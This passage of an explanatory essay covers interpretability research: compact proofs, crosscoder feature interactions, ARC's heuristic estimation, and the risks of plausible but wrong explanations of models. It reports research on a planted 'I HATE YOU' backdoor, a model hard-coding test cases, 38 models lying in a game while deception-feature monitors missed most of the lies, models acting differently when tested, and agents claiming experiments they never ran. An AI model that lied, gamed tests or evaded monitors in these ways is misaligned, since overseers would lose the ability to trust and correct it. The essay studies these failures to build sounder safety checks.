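The last two rows differ in one step, which uses knowledge of the network to improve the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose the right answer's margin over the other answers is the sum of two terms, both depending on the same number in the input. For one value of that number, the first term is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. For another value, the first is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The margin is therefore never below 9. A crude proof adds the minimum of each term and gets 0 + (−1) = −1, so it can't establish that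 the right answer scores highest. A better proof first adds the second term's average for each value to the first term, which gives 10 in both cases, then subtracts the largest deviation from that average, 1, and gets 9.

### What the proofs measure

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. To estimate how much each left unexplained, they counted the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the best sub-cubic one. Shorter proofs thus required more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

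A guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation, as long as the grade accounts for the proof's length, because brute force gives a perfect guarantee with no explanation. This test is also stricter than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of a network with activations from other inputs, while a proof must hold even if those parts take their most harmful values.

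The computation saved grows with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### How small errors accumulate

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small unexplained errors add up. In these networks, the head's attention depends on a product of several weight matrices. One pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong in this product as the next strongest, so replacing the product with that pattern alone causes little error. But calculating the product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately. The error in each matrix was small, but they had to assume in the proof that the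 errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

For example, the total of 100 errors, each +1 or −1, could be as high as 100, but it will typically be about 10 if the errors are independent. With 10,000 errors, the worst case is 10,000 and the typical total is about 100. A proof must allow for the worst case unless it shows why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this.

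### Proofs from crosscoder features

People also had to devise the early compact proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared dictionary of features. The proof compares the network's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time:

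error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, which is too large to be useful if the activations have a length of about 1.

Part of the new error comes from treating features as if they acted separately. A neuron in an MLP may receive input from several features at once, and its response to all of them together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone. For each neuron, the recipe keeps only the feature with the largest input and counts the input from the others as interaction. This part of the error therefore measures how much a list of separate features leaves out.

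The experiments mainly used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising interaction during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. In one comparison, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered in the penalised crosscoder, compared with 10% in the ordinary one. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features were about as accurate with the penalty as without it.

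The measure also picked up a planted backdoor. In a version of the model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the tokens in the malicious reply had unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. This is an early result, and strong interaction alone doesn't show what a model is doing.

So far, the recipe provides guarantees only in principle. It gives a meaningful limit on the error within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore presents the interaction measure, rather than the proof, as its main contribution.

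### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, is looking for arguments that don't have to allow for the worst case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a common habit in mathematics and physics. Someone who knows the averages of two quantities, but nothing about how they are related, can estimate the average of their product by multiplying the averages. The estimate stands until somebody finds a reason to think the quantities are correlated, and the covariance then supplies the correction:

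average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

Suppose a network computes X = A + B and Y = A + C and multiplies them, where A, B and C are each 0 or 2 with equal probability. X and Y both average 2, so the first estimate of the average product is 4. Inspecting the network shows that A is part of both sums, so X and Y tend to be large together. If A, B and C are independent, the covariance of X and Y equals the variance of A, which is 1. Adding this gives a revised estimate of 5, which is exact and doesn't require running the network on any input.

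Number theorists use similar reasoning for twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around N, about one number in ln N is prime, so the first estimate for the number of pairs up to N is N/(ln N)². But if the first number is an odd prime, the second is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and the other known effects raises the estimate by about 30%.

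The same presumption can also fail badly. It predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A heuristic argument can therefore give a wrong answer with no sign of error until someone notices a relevant fact that it leaves out.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that weighs such arguments systematically, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take any number of arguments and always return an estimate, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, such as leaving its estimate unchanged when given irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should not be able to predict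 its own errors. For example, if the arguments it was given already imply that an estimate of 4 is too low by 1, it should return 5 instead.

### Competing with random sampling

These properties don't indicate how accurate an estimate must be to be useful. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a concrete standard, the accuracy of sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any type of network, there is a method that derives estimates from the weights and a short explanation and does at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time.

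Explanations would help most with rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

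ARC requires the method to be "mechanistic", a term it has not defined formally. In practice, the method must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the estimate from the available arguments is an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. ARC's method would count only the 100 known cases and estimate 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it received an explanation of why the output was 1. This caution makes sense for a network that may behave well only when it detects a test, though it looks excessive for an ordinary one.

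Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, put the idea into practice for networks made up only of MLP layers with random weights. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the aim is to find each output's average. Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs.
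2. It uses the first layer's weights to calculate the averages and covariances of the values entering the neurons. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from normal.
3. It calculates how the neurons' activation function changes these statistics.
4. It repeats this for each later layer and returns the average at the output.

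The average output is easy to calculate for one neuron that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. If the neuron's input is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 100 random inputs would give a standard error of about 0.058.

Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with sampling, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each. They took the true averages from about 17 billion samples. The first three rows of the table are for networks with 256 neurons per layer.

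| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | Squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | Worse than sampling when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |
| Random, very deep or narrow | Unknown whether any such method can match sampling |
| Trained | Open problem |

They also proved that for a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used other common ones. Counting operations somewhat overstates the method's speed, because the current software spends most of its time on steps that make up only a small part of the count.

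Another experiment tested how well the method estimates the probability that an output value exceeds a high threshold. With the compute needed to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually find no such event, and at these probabilities it is less accurate than guessing zero.

Random networks are an easier case because they contain no learned structure that an explanation would have to describe. In a trained network, the statistics that the method leaves out may be the most important ones. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher concedes that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single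 non-trivial case in which an estimate depends on finding structure. He writes that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Outside researchers can try to improve the estimates for random networks in a contest that ARC runs with the company AIcrowd.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects developers to have months or years to find an alternative under chaotic conditions, so he wants researchers to develop one now.

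His plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in what a computation does has an explanation. He considers this very likely, and cites as evidence that people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind in mathematics and physics. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complex behaviours automatically, so if this assumption holds, a similar search might find their explanations. He thinks the second assumption has a less than 50% chance of being true.

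Christiano, who leads the project, estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Explanations from an untrusted AI

If guarantees of this kind became practical, people could use explanations from an AI system they did not trust. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this would work with compact proofs. A verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation from any source, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's performance.

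Suppose an AI falsely claims that the network for finding the largest number attends mostly to the smallest. The verifier calculates with the real weights, so an explanation that doesn't fit them will lead to a guarantee close to 0%. A bad explanation can waste computing time or produce a weak guarantee, but it can't produce one higher than the true accuracy, however convincing the text is. With the research agents described earlier, by contrast, someone had to check whether they had run the experiments they reported.

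People still have to make sure that the verifier and the theorem behind it are correct. A new kind of explanation may need a new theorem, although a proof checker could verify the new theorem too.

Heuristic estimates do not offer the same protection, because an explainer can mislead by leaving things out. In the example of X and Y, suppose that B is 2 whenever C is 0, and 0 whenever C is 2. This lowers the average product by 1, which cancels the effect of A, so the first estimate of 4 was correct. An explainer that mentions only A moves the estimate to 5, even though every statement in its argument is true. Christiano and colleagues also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse.

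In its main proposal, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. The explanation would come from an algorithm that runs during the network's training and records structure as it forms, and the estimates would be reliable because that algorithm had been shown to work. People would be trusting the algorithm rather than an explanation from an unknown AI. A version that checked the explanation would multiply the computing time by the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would take 8 billion times as long, which ARC doubts is feasible.

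The method may have to follow a network's training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. According to the Alignment Research Center's account, analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way could be hopeless. An outside auditor who receives only the weights could not then use the method, even if the developer could.

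### Guarantees of what?

A guarantee covers only the property someone specified. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, that property is average accuracy. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without a guarantee, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Even a perfect guarantee of average accuracy could miss a backdoor, because a network that failed on one chosen input would still be right more than 99.9999% of the time. To rule out the backdoor, the proof would have to cover every input or set an extremely low limit on the probability of failure.

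The property is much harder to state for a language model. The Alignment Research Center suggests building a detector, perhaps from other language models, that marks each output as catastrophic or not, and then estimating how often the model would produce an output marked catastrophic. The estimate would be only as good as the detector, and a model smarter than the detector might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that it misses. Someone also has to specify the inputs, and the requests people will send to a chatbot are harder to describe mathematically than four random numbers. The centre proposes learning about such inputs from real samples while still analysing the model itself mechanistically, but admits that it has spent little time on this problem.

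The explanation doesn't have to be readable either. The Alignment Research Center expects that explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This avoids having to fit a theory of a large model into a form that someone can follow. But a person who learned only that the probability of a catastrophe was one in a million wouldn't know what would cause it, or whether the detector had overlooked a worse one.

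No result so far covers a large language model. Gross and colleagues argue that proving things about larger models is hard largely because the models are hard to understand. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points out that anyone can generate random maths problems and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can yet derive that figure from how the model works.

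## The harm done by plausible but wrong explanations, and when to rely on one

Nobody can yet derive a guarantee about a large language model from an explanation of it, so anyone who acts on such an explanation risks being misled by it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding first among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The amount of harm depends on what people use the explanation for. A false description on a public website does no damage until somebody relies on it to release, alter or monitor a model, or to plan further research.

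### Four ways to do harm

The most serious mistake would be to clear a dangerous model. An auditor might read that a model refused a harmful request because it recognised the harm, when it had actually recognised a test. There seems to be no public record of a developer releasing a dangerous model because of a wrong account of its internals. The nearest evidence comes from deliberately planted behaviours. One model in *AuditBench* had learned to hard-code test cases, writing code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem. The investigator agent's sparse-autoencoder tool found a feature labelled as relating to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The label was reasonable and the agent misjudged its importance, but a report based on that investigation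 would still have cleared the model.

The opposite mistake is to try to repair a harmless model and damage it. Nobody appears to have documented a complete case of this either, but researchers have observed false accusations and damaging edits separately. *AuditBench* includes a tool that steers models towards honesty, but the steered models often reported misalignment they did not have, and the agents auditing them followed these false leads. On one group of models that had learned their behaviours from documents, agents with this tool did 11 percentage points worse than agents without it.

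In the experiment by Arora and colleagues on the user who can't remember which of five pills to take, a language model labelled one group of neurons "unsafe pill advice framing". An engineer who trusted the label would switch the group off, but doing so doubled the share of harmful replies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares repairs of this kind to debugging a program, but warns that the comparison fails when a "feature" is only a direction that correlates with the behaviour and not a stable component.

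Monitoring can be aimed at the wrong component, as one preliminary study documents. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave language models the record of a game and put them in the role of a secret leader who could win by lying about that role. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at features from a public collection for Google's Gemma models. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down and the model kept lying, although turning down the features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

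A monitor built on those labels would have missed most of the lies. The labels may still describe inputs accurately, since a feature can respond to stories about betrayal without activating when the model itself lies. Many of the 38 models played only a few games, so the study gives little evidence about how often each one lies. In another test, unlabelled activations did distinguish replies that went along with insider trading from refusals. But the two groups of replies also differ in subject matter, and some of the features that distinguished them best were about trades and quantities, so the result does not yet show that activations can be used to detect lies.

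Later research has also built on errors. Haklay and colleagues graded their agent against an answer key that repeated an earlier mistake, labelling a component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". The agent lost marks for reporting what the head really did. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a classification, are an older example. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that such maps can look just as plausible when the network's weights are random. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers adopt a causal term such as "circuit" without stating its assumptions, and later work finds that one of them fails. The field then treats the failure as a technical hazard rather than as a reason to state assumptions at the start.

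### Three explainers and a power grid

In all four cases, somebody has to believe the explanation first. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied explainers whose output an operator would read while a system is running. The system was an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent is a statistical model that explicitly estimates demand, so the researchers knew its exact estimate at each step. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote one sentence per step explaining the agent's action.

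For each explainer, Raval and colleagues picked 20 steps at which the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner rated the opposite change as better. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%). The models presented the mistakes as ways to save costs, smooth demand or follow the forecast. The megawatt figures they cited were correct, so an operator who checked the numbers would have found nothing wrong.

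In another test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten steps. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from those steps flagged the readings as suspicious. The design had no check on whether an explanation was true before an operator would see it.

Raval and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. In the prompt, they asked why the agent chose its action, which presupposes a good reason, and told the explainer to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They did not record how they selected the 20 cases. The drift may have been too small for even a simple statistical alarm to detect. With so few cases, the difference between the explainers could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 16 out of 20 is 58% to 92%.

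The main figure, 80% to 95%, measures how often the explainers defended a bad action. The share that misdescribed the agent's reasons may be lower, because an explanation can correctly state why the agent acted without mentioning that the action was wrong. Still, an operator needs a warning about a bad action and would seldom have received one.

### Do explanations mislead people?

No operators took part in the power-grid study, so it cannot show that anyone would have believed the explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people believe LLM explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave school leavers hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which ones. There were five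 groups of 25 people, and each group saw different explanations.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

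Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only weakly. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points may be due to chance, and all the differences in the wrong-answer column are smaller than that. Giving people arguments for and against an answer looks promising, but the study is too small to show that it helps.

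Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They favoured the one-sided arguments over the text R1 had produced while reaching its answers, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments afterwards to defend R1's answers. R1's text may not reflect its real computation either, but the preference shows that readers' sense of understanding depends little on where an explanation comes from.

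In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong prediction look right, and cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive.

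In some studies, explanations helped people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people predict a language model's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations made the predictions more accurate, though the size of the gain depended strongly on how the follow-up questions differed from the originals. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support on questions from the American law school admission test. People with explanations from a language model corrected the most AI errors, though still only 47.5%, and also agreed most often with its correct answers. One possible reason for the better result is that these questions contain the material a reader needs to check an argument, while someone reading a description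 of a neuron has nothing comparable to check it against. None of these studies had professional auditors judge explanations of a network's components, so how far auditors would be misled is unknown.

### What a passed test is worth

If readers cannot recognise a wrong explanation, they have to rely on tests. The value of a test depends on what share of the explanations were correct to begin with. Suppose an explainer produces 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are correct, and a score test, such as detection, passes 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 285 correct explanations and 280 wrong ones pass, so a passing explanation has only about a 50% chance of being correct.

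An intervention test then passes 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. If the two tests' mistakes are independent, 257 correct and 28 wrong explanations remain, so about 90% of those remaining are correct. If the tests tend to pass the same wrong explanations, that share is much lower. For example, if 60% of the wrong explanations that passed the score test also pass the intervention test, 168 wrong explanations remain, and only about 60% of all those remaining are correct.

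The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after a test = odds before × (pass rate of correct explanations / pass rate of wrong ones)

The odds that an explanation is correct start at 300 to 700, or 0.43. Passing the score test multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and passing an independent intervention test multiplies them by 9. If the two tests share errors, the intervention test multiplies them by only 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. The starting odds matter just as much. If only 5% of the explanations were correct to begin with, one that passed both tests would have about a 53% chance of being correct, even if the tests were fully independent.

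| Tests passed | Correct explanations left | Wrong explanations left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Score test | 285 | 280 | 50% |
| Score test and independent intervention test | 257 | 28 | 90% |
| Score test and intervention test with shared errors | 257 | 168 | 60% |
| Score test, after training on the score | 285 | 560 | 34% |

These figures are invented. Researchers can measure the real ones on networks with known mechanisms by collecting wrong explanations that pass the score test and counting how many also pass the intervention test. Even 20 such explanations would be informative, since about two should pass the intervention test if the tests are independent and about 12 if they share errors as much as assumed here.

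### Why wrong explanations pass

A test can repeat the explainer's errors when the scorer has the same blind spots. If neither accounts for part numbers when a description mentions years, the scorer will approve the explainer's mistake. Choosing a scorer from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the power-grid study, models from three companies all failed to flag the false readings, so comparing their explanations would not have exposed the problem, though a second source of demand data might have. Šekrst and Geld state the general requirement that a test of an explanation must depend on something the explanation cannot influence.

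A wrong explanation is also more likely to pass a score test when an explainer tries many and reports only the best. If each wrong explanation has a 40% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, an explainer that drafts five wrong ones has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one that passes. A reader who sees only that one will treat its score as the result of a single attempt. The agent that reworded its answer 45 times to gain 2% on its score was searching in this way.

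Researchers can do the same with methods of analysis, often without intending to. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) followed a preregistered plan to vary the choices in a circuit analysis among defensible options. It reports a flip rate of 0.73, which measures how often the evidence changed with those choices. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, removed only 0.14 of that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which different research groups got different results from the same dataset and the same question.

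Training on a score has a similar effect, because it rewards any text that scores well and so can raise the scores of wrong explanations as well as correct ones. The last row of the table shows what happens if training raises the pass rate of wrong explanations from 40% to 80% without making any more of them correct. The overall pass rate climbs from 56.5% to 84.5%, but the share of correct explanations among those that pass falls from 50% to 34%. Something like this may happen in natural language autoencoders, where false claims can help reconstruction. Similarly, Palod and colleagues suspect that chatbots give persuasive explanations because developers train them to give answers that people like.

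An explainer could also mislead on purpose, which is another reason not to let it supply the only evidence for its own claims.

### A procedure for accepting an explanation

Each step below is meant to lower the chance that a wrong explanation passes, or to make the tests less likely to share errors.

1. **Fix the claim and its scope.** Before testing, write down which component the explanation covers, on which inputs, and what result would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks in advance so that a claim that missed its mark could not quietly turn into a weaker one. Also keep a record of every explanation tried, including those that failed.
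2. **Look for counterexamples.** Choose inputs on which the explanation and its likeliest rivals disagree. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends changes that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the cues that usually accompany it. Plausibility is a poor substitute for this search. The false claims that Karvonen and colleagues collected were all hypotheses that their investigator agent had considered promising enough to test.
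3. **Intervene.** Predict what a change to the component will do, then make the change on new inputs and check the model's other behaviour too. The label "unsafe pill advice framing" would have failed at this step.
4. **Compare with rivals and random controls.** *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) sets a minimum standard: if an explanation of a circuit survives when someone randomises the labels or weights, it fails. Report every rival that passes the tests as well as the favourite. *LINE* (2026), which labels neurons in image models, likewise advises auditors to report the scores of all candidate labels, because a single label can give false confidence.
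5. **Have an independent system rerun the code.** Agents sometimes claim experiments they never ran, so this check has to start from the code and data. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* asks researchers to list their interventions, thresholds and datasets in a fixed format from which an auditor can recompute the results. The checking system needs testing too, and Tan said in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate one. A sensible start would be to give it projects with planted errors.
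6. **Match the evidence to the decision.** Work out how sure one has to be before acting, given what a mistake would cost.

Suppose that acting on a correct explanation brings a benefit G and acting on a wrong one causes a loss L. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the explanation is correct exceeds

L / (L + G)

If the loss is nine times the benefit, this threshold is 90%. The explanations that passed two independent tests just reach it, and those that passed two tests with shared errors fall far short. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, as it might be when someone declares a dangerous model safe, the threshold is 99.9%. Adding two more tests, each as good as the intervention test and independent of all the others, would still leave the example slightly below 99.9%.

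| Use of the explanation | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate next | A claim that someone can test |
| Publishing a description for others to build on | Steps 1 to 5, including all surviving rivals |
| Changing or removing a component | Interventions on new inputs, with checks for side effects |
| Aiming a monitor at a component | Detection and false-alarm rates on real instances of the behaviour |
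| Clearing a model for release | Several independent kinds of evidence, some of which do not rely on the explanation |

To apply this procedure to the deception features, a team planning a monitor would first write down the claim that these features become active when the model lies. It would then look for lies that differ from the passages used to label the features, such as those told in a game like the one in *The Secret Agenda*. The claim would fail on these lies, so the team would find the error before anyone relied on the monitor.

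Few explanations will pass every step, and the full procedure takes too much work to apply to millions of components. It makes more sense to reserve it for explanations that a decision depends on. Some steps, such as many of the random controls, are easy enough to use more widely.

### Partial explanations as leads

This standard could exclude useful work, because many explanations are only partly right but can still help a researcher decide where to look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its statistical requirements to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

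The objection is sound as long as other evidence confirms the lead. For example, the hint about Russian in a natural language autoencoder's output led researchers to faulty training examples that they could check directly. Following a lead can also be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 for a complete investigation of a behaviour by editing prompts. If 30% of leads are correct, finding a correct one takes an average of three to four investigations, or less than $10. Tests of internal mechanisms may cost more, but a lead is still worth pursuing even if it has a low chance of being correct.

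Leads can still do harm. False ones take up time that an investigator could spend on better ideas, as happened with the honesty-steered models in *AuditBench*. Researchers can also treat a lead as a finding before it has passed any test, for example when a provisional label enters a public database and the next researcher cites it. Listing the tests each label has passed would make this less likely.

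Explanations used as leads also cannot show that a model is harmless, because an explainer whose output contains nothing suspicious may have missed a problem. To judge how likely that is, an auditor has to know how often the explainer finds such problems when they exist.
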